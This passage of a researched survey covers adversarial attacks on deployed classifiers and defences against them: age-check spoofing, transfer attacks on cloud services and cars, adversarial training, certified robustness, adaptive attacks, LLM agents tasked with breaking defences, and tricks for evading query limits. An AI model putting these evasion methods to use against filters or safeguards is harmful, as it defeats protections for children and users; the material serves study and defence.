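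Those answers cover every kind of age check, not just face scans. According to Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there's a solution*, 32% of the children had got around a check. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* notes that the most common method, mentioned by 13% of children, was entering a false date of birth, which involves no classifier error. The survey is good evidence that many children get past age checks, but the moustache is a single reported case and doesn't show how often face scans fail.

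Companies that provide age checks also say that reports of failures overlook liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof, VPN bypass claims called into question* reports that a 13-year-old in Australia told the BBC she had passed Snapchat's check with a photo of her mother. K-ID, one of Snapchat's suppliers, called this "extremely improbable", saying its technology can recognise still images. The head of Yoti, another provider, said that liveness detection is a basic requirement and that the standard tests for it start with photographs. But in the UK, the pornography company AVS Group received a fine starting at £1 million because the age checks on its sites lacked liveness detection.

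Liveness detection, however, addresses a different trick, such as a child holding up a photograph of their mother. The age estimate may be correct for the mother, but the system has wrongly accepted a photograph. A child with a drawn moustache is a live person, so a test that only checks for photographs and screens should not reject them. A system that asks for a video might detect the drawing as the child moves. Shen and colleagues accept that such systems may be more robust, but they didn't test any.

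Sarridis and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own results. An operator may combine the face estimate with other evidence, such as the user's contacts and activity, which could correct an error in the estimate. The researchers call it "an open question" whether the tricks would still work on a complete system. Their results therefore apply most directly to a service that relies on the face estimate alone.

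### Attacks on cloud services and cars

Attackers who can't examine the product or see its scores have to rely on transfer from a stand-in model. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested this on image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They used each of 180 combinations of stand-in, training method and attack to alter the same 200 photographs. They sent the altered photographs to the services but did not use the answers to improve the attacks.

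In a test with ten kinds of object, the services misclassified an average of 6.4% (Alibaba) to 23.2% (Google) of the altered photographs. For 2.9% to 10.0% of the photographs, they gave the same wrong label as the stand-in. In a separate test, services classified faces as male or female with average error rates of 2.8% to 11.7%. Google did not offer this task. Papernot and colleagues' attacks on digit classifiers trained by Amazon and Google had succeeded about 90% of the time, but they used queries, large changes and much simpler images.

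The averages describe an attacker who picks a method at random, and better methods fooled the services more often. Two single-step attacks succeeded 7 to 8 percentage points more often than a universal perturbation, while projected gradient descent, which takes many steps, did almost no better than the universal perturbation. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that many-step attacks can overfit to the stand-in model.

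Other laboratory findings did not carry over. Mao and colleagues found that no type of stand-in was consistently best, although an earlier study had favoured one family of networks. A network of medium depth could do better than simpler or deeper ones. Demontis and colleagues had found simpler stand-ins better on average, but they defined complexity by how much the loss varies, not by the number of layers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Increasing κ, the safety margin in Carlini and Wagner's attack, often did not improve transfer. The Euclidean size of the change predicted success better than the largest change to any pixel.

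The error rates are less exact than they look, because a commercial service may return several labels for one picture and use different names from the attacker's. If a service labels a baseball "sports", someone has to decide whether that is correct. Mao and colleagues matched the labels by hand and ignored those with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon and below 10% for the others. They therefore warn against ranking the services by these results. The error rates also include any photographs that a service would have misclassified without an attack.

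*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 with stickers meant to stop them recognising a stop sign or a speed limit sign. Three published attacks, two stand-in models and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and the researchers tried each one three times. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

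Both successes were against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and neither attack worked on speed limit signs for that car. One of the attacks had succeeded less than 20% of the time in its designers' own transfer tests, so a commercial product can also be easier to fool than a research model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reported consistent success against a commercial car. Success against one vehicle is weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

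Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second. They still had it in memory a minute after the researchers hid it, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. Suppose a car checks for a sign at 20 moments as it approaches, and a sticker hides the sign at each moment with a probability of 0.9. By the usual measure, the attack is 90% successful. But a car with this kind of memory misses the sign only if the attack works all 20 times, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, if the moments are independent. Memory helps an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there. If that attack works with a probability of 0.1 at each moment, the probability that it works at least once is 0.88.

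Memory can't explain all the failures, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks the researchers tried, and the car they fooled had memory. The attacks on the car without memory must have failed for another reason, most likely because they did not transfer to its model. The researchers also drove at only 5 miles an hour, in sunshine, and had to recreate the three attacks because the attacks' designers hadn't released the code.

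These two studies show that a high success rate on research models is a poor predictor of success against a commercial product. They are weaker evidence that commercial products are safe, because attacks have improved. Liu and colleagues later attacked GPT-4o using many stand-in models at once and reported success rates above 90%. The low rates in the two studies may therefore be partly due to the attacks the researchers chose.

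### Researchers, ordinary users and criminals

Researchers discovered the weaknesses in Cylance and Proofpoint, and the accounts from Skylight, the CERT Coordination Center, MITRE and Proofpoint don't mention anyone using them to commit a crime. The boy with the eyebrow pencil did want to get past the check, but he was not a criminal and probably knew nothing about the model. The best evidence about criminals is still Apruzzese and colleagues' collection of phishing pages, whose makers used simple tricks that seemed to need no gradients.

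Malware is harder to alter because the changed file still has to work. The security company Rapid7 (2024) considers universal perturbations for malware, single changes that disguise many different files, far harder to make than they appear. The text that Skylight's researchers added to their files was close to one, and they found it without computing a perturbation. But the attack depended on a bias that another product might not have.

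A 2025 test used new malware instead of disguised copies of old files. Researchers at the Black Hat security conference reported that AI-generated malware got past Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, about 8% of the time. *AI-Generated Malware Bypasses Microsoft Defender 8% of the Time*, by Gridinsoft, which sells a competing product, takes the low rate as a sign that Defender works well against most such threats. That is fair if an attacker sends out every program the AI writes. But an attacker who can test the programs on their own copy of Defender would need about 12 attempts, on average, to find one that passes, and could then send only that one.

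Confirmed criminal use of computed adversarial examples is hard to find in the public record, but successful cases may never enter it. If antivirus software misses a malicious file, the victim may discover the infection without learning why the software failed. An investigator would have to recover the file, notice the alterations, and work out whether the attacker had calculated them or found them by trial and error. Researchers publish their successes, so the record probably overstates their share of attacks, though it can't show by how much.

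### What the cases have in common

In the Cylance and Proofpoint cases, the most useful information came from features meant to help customers. Cylance's log and Proofpoint's headers showed numerical scores, which let an outsider measure the effect of each change. Cylance's list of exceptions, probably a way to correct mistakes, also helped identify text that made the model more likely to rate a file as safe. Keeping the training data secret did not prevent either attack.

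The teenagers in the age-check studies need no such access, because they can guess that the classifier treats beards and wrinkles as signs of age. Someone attacking an antivirus program could not guess which text makes a file look harmless, and had to get that information from the product. This may be why crude disguises fooled some age estimators more often than carefully computed changes fooled the cloud services, although the studies used different measures and the disguises were much more visible.

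The successful attacks also changed something that was easy to alter and strongly influenced the score. Adding text to a malicious program doesn't stop it from running, and drawing on a child's face doesn't change the child's age. Cylance responded by removing some of the features that were easiest to manipulate. That is harder to do for an age estimator, because the face's appearance is the only evidence available to it.

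Each company or industry group replied, in part, that the researchers had fooled one component and not the whole system. Other checks may catch what a classifier misses, so the objection is reasonable. But Cylance's other components failed to stop the altered programs that Skylight ran. Proofpoint and the age-check companies have described their additional protections but have not published how often these attacks succeed against their complete systems. The traffic-sign study tested complete products, where most attacks failed but two worked every time on one car.

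## Training models to resist, and what it costs

Cylance responded to Skylight's attack by removing the features that were easiest to tamper with. Adversarial training keeps the features but changes what the classifier learns from them, by training it on attacks against itself. Researchers have tested this defence more than any other, and it makes image classifiers much harder to fool. But it needs far more computation than ordinary training and usually makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs.

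### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues put the attacker's problem inside the defender's:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner part is the white-box attack described earlier. The outer part is training, which looks for parameters θ that keep the worst-case loss low across the training set. In practice, the program repeats three steps:

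1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run projected gradient descent on each example, often for ten steps.
3. Adjust the parameters as in ordinary training, but using the altered inputs with their true labels.

The program has to compute new changes each time, because the parameters have moved since it last saw the same example.

In the earlier cat-and-dog example, a classifier that weights shape by 1 and texture by 40 gets 98.7% of ordinary photographs right, but only 7.6% once an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2. Any weight on texture makes the worst case worse, so adversarial training drives that weight towards zero. A classifier that uses only shape gets 84% of ordinary photographs right and 79% under attack.

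If the worst-case loss is low enough for every input, no permitted change can fool the model, but projected gradient descent only estimates that loss. Training against a weak attack can achieve very little. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes spam classifiers built on language models of several sizes. After they were trained against an attack that tries random word fragments, a stronger, gradient-guided attack still succeeded at least 10% of the time against every one of them.

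Each attack step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step attack makes a training step take about nine times as much computation. Robust models also benefit from being large, as Mądry and colleagues found, and from very large training sets. The best model for CIFAR-10 learned from 300 million artificial images in addition to the dataset's 50,000 training photographs.

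### Where the best models stand

RobustBench lists each model's lowest known robust accuracy, whether it was measured with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. Including adaptive attacks changes the order of the top models. MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the modification reduced that to 73.10%, and RobustBench now ranks the model second.

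The table gives the best listed models by this measure, with figures in per cent. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255 on the CIFAR collections and 4 on ImageNet. The last two columns come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The final column is an average over all the robust models for which Bunzel found an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

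| Photographs | Best robust model, under attack | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack | Average clean accuracy lost, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 93.68 | 99.50 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 75.22 | 96.08 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 59.68 | 78.62 | 91.00 | 8.5 points |

An ordinary network in the same ranking classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but 0% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' model reaches 44.04% under attack, so the best robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since their paper. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy from a model with about a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images. That model isn't in the ranking's list of downloadable models.

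These figures are still low for a gatekeeping classifier. An attacker with full knowledge of the leading CIFAR-10 model can make it misclassify about 21% of the photographs it would otherwise classify correctly. If the attacker can use any of ten unrelated photographs, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.787¹⁰, or about 91%.

### What ordinary users lose

How much clean accuracy a robust model loses depends on which ordinary model it is compared with. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 is 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network in the ranking and 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the leading robust model is 2.1 points more accurate than the ranking's ordinary network, which is much smaller and older, but 12.4 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

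Comparing models of the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of the training method. Bunzel found exact architecture matches for only 90 models, and matched another 94 with a related architecture. Even exact matches may understate how much accuracy robust training loses, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional training data. The accuracy gap has narrowed over time. The average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

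On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model is 93.68% accurate on unattacked images and the best ordinary model is 99.50% accurate, so the robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on them. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image and all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice only when attacks make up more than 7.3% of inputs. For ImageNet, the figure is about 17%. If only one input in a thousand is an attack, a successful attack has to do about 80 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake before the robust CIFAR-10 model is the better choice.

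Robust models can also do worse than ordinary ones in some everyday conditions, such as fog. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four models on a thousand CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three robust models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage.

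Combining models can recover some of the accuracy lost to robust training. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, it classifies 83.08% of unaltered photographs correctly, almost 8 points more than the leading robust model, and loses less than 1 point under attack, according to Croce and colleagues. The trade-off is worse on CIFAR-10, where it gains 1.5 points on unaltered photographs and loses 4 under attack.

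### Forecasts of what more computing would bring

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps and the use of artificial images, then fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computation:

robust accuracy = C × (computation)^0.01

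The exponent is so small that ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Reaching 70% would take about five million times the computation. But another team had already reached 71% when the study appeared, so the curve was a poor guide to the field as a whole. The curve described training recipes that used at most a million artificial images, and the best of the 320 models reached 60.14%. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published model and got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%. They found that extra computation helped more when the training set included artificial images, and recommended research in that direction.

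Bartoldson and colleagues followed that direction a year later. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality, and fitted the formula

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants that describe how quickly the loss falls with larger networks and more images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Better images reduce E, but not to zero. According to the formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfect images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

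The formula also indicated that earlier teams had used networks that were too large and trained them on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy by about 1 point using the same computation as the previous leader and a network less than a third the size. They reached 73.71% with more computation.

To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under attack. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong object that the model predicted. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.5%. If people would also recognise everything the model got right, their accuracy would average 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The result supports the earlier point that a change within the budget can still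 alter what a picture shows, although three people from one team are a very small sample and the images measure only 32 by 32 pixels.

Nobody has come close enough to 90% to test the forecast. The 2024 model still leads the CIFAR-10 ranking, but Bunzel notes that it has no models from after 2024, so researchers may have moved on to other problems. Wang's result suggests that a large increase in scale can still help on ImageNet.

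The outlook for text filters may be better. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* measures how much computation it takes to train a spam classifier until the gradient-guided attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. That computation grows roughly as the 0.55 to 0.66 power of the model's size. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much computation for its defence and ten times as much for its original training, so defence would take a smaller share of the total as models grow. However, even with a success rate just under 10%, a spammer who can send many different messages could still get plenty of them past the filter.

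### Proving that no small change works

A classifier that does well under attack may still fail against a better attack, unless a mathematical proof rules one out. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and gives the most common answer.

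Suppose the noise in each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the top answer for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies. If p is above one half, no change with an L2 length below this radius can alter the vote:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that leaves a share p of the bell curve below it. For p = 0.99 it is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

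If the region the classifier labels "cat" ends at a flat boundary and 99% of the noisy copies fall on the cat side, the original image must lie 2.326 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary. An attacker who moves the image a shorter distance leaves more than half the copies on the cat side, so the vote is still "cat". Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary makes the attack easier, so the proof covers every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented.

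Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker can change one pixel value from 0 to 1 (a distance of 1) but not two (a distance of 1.41). If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, each of its 3,072 values can shift by about 5 brightness levels out of 255. In a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, each value can shift by about half a level.

This defense takes a lot of computation at run time because the program has to estimate p. To establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, it must classify at least 688 noisy copies and get the same answer every time. If even one copy gets a different answer, it needs more copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. Even with the minimum of 688, a filter that handles 10 million items a day would have to run its model almost 7 billion times a day.

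The noise also makes classification harder because it hides part of the picture. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier got 67% of unaltered photographs right, and they could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49%. More noise can extend the radius, but with σ = 0.5, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 57%.

Other methods use a program called a verifier, which checks the network's calculations and tries to prove that no change within the budget can make it misclassify a given input. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test inputs for which the verifier finds a proof. This can't exceed accuracy under AutoAttack, because no attack within the budget can succeed on an input with a valid proof. One network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and scores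 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the verifier finds a proof for almost every image that withstands AutoAttack. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly.

### Why robustness may cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that on some data, a model can't maximize both accuracy and robustness. In their artificial task, one feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the attacker can't reverse it. Many other features are each only slightly informative. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each one by 0.06 away from the label makes that prediction wrong 99.9% of the time.

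To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier has to rely on the weak features in some cases where the sturdy one is wrong, and the attacker can exploit that reliance. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the sturdy feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an error rate of e on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most e × p / (1 − p) under attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. One that uses only the sturdy feature is 95% accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack.

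The proof applies to data in which the sturdy evidence is imperfect, which may not be true of photographs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that any two CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes differ by more than 0.2 in at least one pixel value. Attacks are usually allowed to change each pixel value by only about 0.03, so the altered versions of a cat photograph never overlap with those of a dog photograph. A rule that is both accurate and robust on these photographs must therefore exist, although training may not find it. MixedNUTS's result on CIFAR-100 also suggests that some of the accuracy loss from training is avoidable.

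Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the usual definition of robustness creates part of the conflict with accuracy, because it requires the same answer throughout the budget, even where the correct answer should become less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 doubtful images show that this happens. But Pang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model still classifies only 89.01% of unaltered photographs correctly, so a better definition has not eliminated the loss of accuracy in practice.

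Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) offered a different explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In one artificial task, a single training example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but with any training method, a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. By that rule, a robust classifier for photographs of 299 by 299 pixels would need about nine times as many examples as one for CIFAR-10 photographs. In a second task, where each input value was either high or low, rounding the values first removed most of the need for more data, so the requirement depends on the kind of input.

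The extra examples don't have to be real or labelled by hand. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 59.53% with additional photographs that had no human labels, and later teams used artificial images. These results support Schmidt and colleagues' account. If Bartoldson and colleagues' forecast is right, though, more data can't provide the last 10 points of robust accuracy, because some of the attacked images no longer match their labels.

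### What a budget leaves out

A model that resists one kind of change may not resist another. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports a network with 44.40% robust accuracy against small changes to every pixel value, the kind it had trained on. Its robust accuracy was 21.76% against an L1 attack, which limits the total change but can concentrate it in a few pixels. Li tested 706 robust models in *OODRobustBench* and found that they lost much of their robustness on unfamiliar data and against unfamiliar attacks. Models that did better on the standard test also tended to do better on these, so the training helps, but Li predicts that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under such conditions.

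Attackers of a gatekeeping classifier have little reason to keep their changes within the size limit that the defense assumes. A guarantee for small changes doesn't cover stubble drawn on a face, text copied from a game or a rewritten email.

The attachment filter shows how an attacker can get past adversarial training by making more changes than the training budget allowed. Suppose training changes the weight of each comment from −0.3 to −0.1. The file now scores 3.7 before the attacker adds any comments and 3.1 after six, so the filter still blocks it. If the training budget was six comments, the filter passes its test. But the attacker can easily add a seventh, which lowers the score to 3.0 and lets the file through.

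In principle, the set S in Mądry and colleagues' formula can contain any changes, including every edit that leaves a malicious file working. But the training program would then have to search those edits repeatedly for every example and check that the altered files still worked. Nobody can list all the ways to rewrite a program or an email, so some edits would be missing from S.

For some edits, a builder can remove the limit altogether. If the attachment filter never subtracts anything for comments or pages, adding them can't lower the score, however many the attacker adds. But the filter can then no longer use those features as evidence that a file is harmless, so it will probably block more harmless files by mistake. It also remains vulnerable to an attacker who rewrites the two scripts as one.

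## Input checks, secrecy, query limits and updates

Adversarial training changes what the classifier learns. An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and add defenses around it, such as a program that cleans each input, a limit on attempts or a second check. Most of these defenses stop some attackers but tend to fail against one who plans for them.

### Cleaning the input

Many adversarial changes are small and precise, so a defender may try to erase them before classification by compressing the image, rounding its pixel values or repainting parts of it. For example, if a program rounds every brightness value to the nearest 0.1, an attacker's change from 0.52 to 0.53 disappears because both values become 0.5.

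Rounding also disables the usual attack, projected gradient descent, by removing the gradient it relies on. A tiny change in a pixel almost always leaves the rounded value, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The gradient is then zero and the attack fails, which makes the classifier look robust even though slightly larger changes can still affect it. If the attacker raises a pixel from 0.52 to 0.56, the rounded value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the defence turns a change of 0.04 into one of 0.1. The attacker only needs a way to find out which pixels to raise.

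*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a simple way to attack a system that cleans images, for example by rounding, before classifying them. The attack runs the whole system to get the classifier's output, but calculates the gradient as if the cleaning step had left the image unchanged. This is nearly true, because cleaning is supposed to leave the image looking the same. Each step of the attack is slightly off, but the errors matter little over many steps.

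A defence can hide gradients in two other ways. If it alters each input at random, the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, as Athalye and colleagues did for their 3D-printed turtle. If the defence cleans the input through a long chain of calculations, the gradient may shrink to nothing or become extremely large. The attacker can avoid this chain by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

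The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four defences from one 2018 conference when attacked with these methods. The rows can't be compared because the defences used different photographs and budgets.

| Defence | Designers' own test | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image (best versions) | over 60 | 0 |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8 | 0.0 |
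| Moving the image towards a more typical one | 46 | 9 |
| Recoding brightness as ones and zeros, with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |

The last defence did worse than adversarial training without the recoding, which gave 47% accuracy on the same photographs with the same attack budget. The recoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the classifier never learned to withstand a strong one.

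### Warning signs

A tester can suspect hidden gradients when results come out in an order that makes no sense. The 2018 paper lists five such signs:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack;
- an attack without access to the model succeeds more often than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none;
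- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The recoding defence showed the second sign in its designers' own tests, where a white-box attack left accuracy at 80% but adversarial examples transferred from another model cut it to 67%.

Researchers then began to treat the list of five signs as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. The signs don't cover every case, so their absence isn't evidence that the gradients are sound. The 2018 paper had already said that the signs might not identify all cases.

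### Why each defence needs its own attack

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is final, using everything the threat model lets an attacker know about the defence. Almost no published defence had faced one in 2017, but nearly all had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether evaluations had really improved. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and got past all of them. In most cases, the defended classifier was no more accurate under attack than an ordinary one.

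The attacks needed no new techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. One of the thirteen defences was the Xiao classifier from the AutoAttack comparison, which resisted FAB but not Square Attack. Each of its layers keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient at nearby points. Against defences like this, a query attack that uses only the scores can work better than one that uses the gradient, even when the attacker has the model.

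Attackers need a different approach against detectors, which try to recognise altered inputs rather than clean them. Tramèr and colleagues often beat detectors by choosing an ordinary photograph from another class and altering the attacked image until the network's internal values for it matched those for the photograph. The classifier then gives the photograph's label, and a detector that examines those values finds nothing unusual. Some detection methods are easier to beat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that one published detection measure missed adversarial examples made without any knowledge of it, as long as they fooled the classifier with high confidence.

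MeanSparse, whose CIFAR-10 score fell under an adapted attack, is a small example of the same problem. It flattens small variations in a trained network's internal values, which hides part of the gradient, much as rounding does. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, RobustBench lists its robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 44.78%, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified network. An attack that ignores the flattening when it calculates the gradient lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy to 42.25%, leaving no measurable gain.

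Newer cleaning methods are harder to evaluate because they use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The defence adds noise to the input, which should drown out the adversarial change, and the model then removes the noise over many steps. Calculating an exact gradient through all those steps takes a lot of memory, so early testers used approximations. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) instead ran projected gradient descent with gradients averaged over random runs. It measured 46.84% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for DiffPure, the best-known method of this kind. AutoAttack had succeeded less often against DiffPure. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) calculated exact gradients and also found DiffPure weaker than its designers had reported.

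Attacks that assume cleaning leaves the image unchanged work badly against cleaning with diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that diffusion models noticeably alter even unattacked images, whereas blurring and compression barely do. It also finds that the cleaning seldom restores the original image and mostly smooths the adversarial change into something less harmful. A tester who relied on this assumption could therefore mistake the attack's failure for real robustness.

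### Agents that write the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. If so, breaking an unusual defence would at least require expert labour. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving defences to agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. Their best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercise-style defences and 37% of the real ones. The strongest single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%.

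In an earlier version of their paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) give an agent a defence's code, a thousand images and a perturbation budget. The agent breaks the defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half the normal level. The 51 real defences are programs released with research papers or rewritten by other researchers. The 24 exercises come from a Google course and implement published ideas in simplified code.

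Much of the difficulty lay in ordinary programming. In that version, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences to accept an image and return an answer in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version didn't contain. Hidden gradients were the other obstacle, and the agents never found the right fix when a gradient existed but didn't help the attack.

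These results are from 2025, and the models tested have since been replaced by their makers. The project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between 87% and 37% came partly from messy code, which better programming agents can overcome, so the figure for real defences is probably higher today. Research on attacks against language models supports this. Agents in *Claudini* (2026) designed attacks that outperformed more than 30 published methods, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) got past 12 defences.

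Cost matters here as much as the success rate. In the earlier version, running an agent against one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. A defence that works only until someone studies it protects for much less time if the study costs a few dollars. However, the agents had the defence's code, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial filter.

### Limits on attempts

An attacker without the model may have to learn from the filter's answers, and an operator can make those answers harder to get. Debenedetti and colleagues use a formula that adds a penalty for every flagged query. To estimate that penalty, they looked at Facebook's published rules, which bar a user from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten.

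They then attacked a commercial detector of sexual images. The ordinary attack needed 225 queries per image, of which the detector flagged 172. An attacker who abandons each account after seven flagged queries would therefore need 25 accounts. A redesigned attack made 311 queries per image, but only 79 were flagged, so it would need 12 accounts. The changes, at 32 brightness levels out of 255, were noticeable, but the pictures still showed the same thing.

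An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries with a method from an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Suppose the attacker blends an allowed image into a forbidden one in 1,000 small steps and wants to find where the filter starts to block. Testing the middle and halving the range each time takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about five of them. Starting from the allowed image and moving one step at a time may take 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last. As a compromise, the attacker can move 32 steps at a time until the filter blocks, then search that stretch one step at a time. This takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

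An operator who counts only violations therefore encourages attackers to search slowly and carefully. Limiting all uploads would hinder that search, but would also affect people who post many harmless pictures.

Neither limit does much against an attacker with a stand-in model, because the attacker can search for adversarial examples on it privately. Examples found this way succeed less often, but seven violations leave room for several tries. If each transferred example has an independent 15% chance of passing, at least one of seven will pass about 68% of the time. Limits do help if the attacker has to train the stand-in on the target's outputs, since the training set needs examples that the target blocks, and each of those is a flagged query. An attacker with labelled public data can train the stand-in without those queries.

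### Recognising a search in progress

A query attack sends many slightly different versions of one input, which ordinary users rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of each account's queries and checking it for such a sequence. Their program reduces every image to a short list of numbers, chosen so that similar images get similar lists. If a new query is too close on average to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history, the operator bans the account.

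An attacker can spread queries over many accounts, so a later system, Blacklight, keeps a single query history for all users. It rounds the pixel values, turns overlapping stretches of the image into coded fingerprints, and keeps 50 per image. When a new image shares too many fingerprints with an earlier one, Blacklight refuses to classify it. No query attack succeeded in its designers' tests. The history fills up, so the operator clears it about once a day. The designers estimated that an attacker who stopped at each refusal and waited for the next clearing would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

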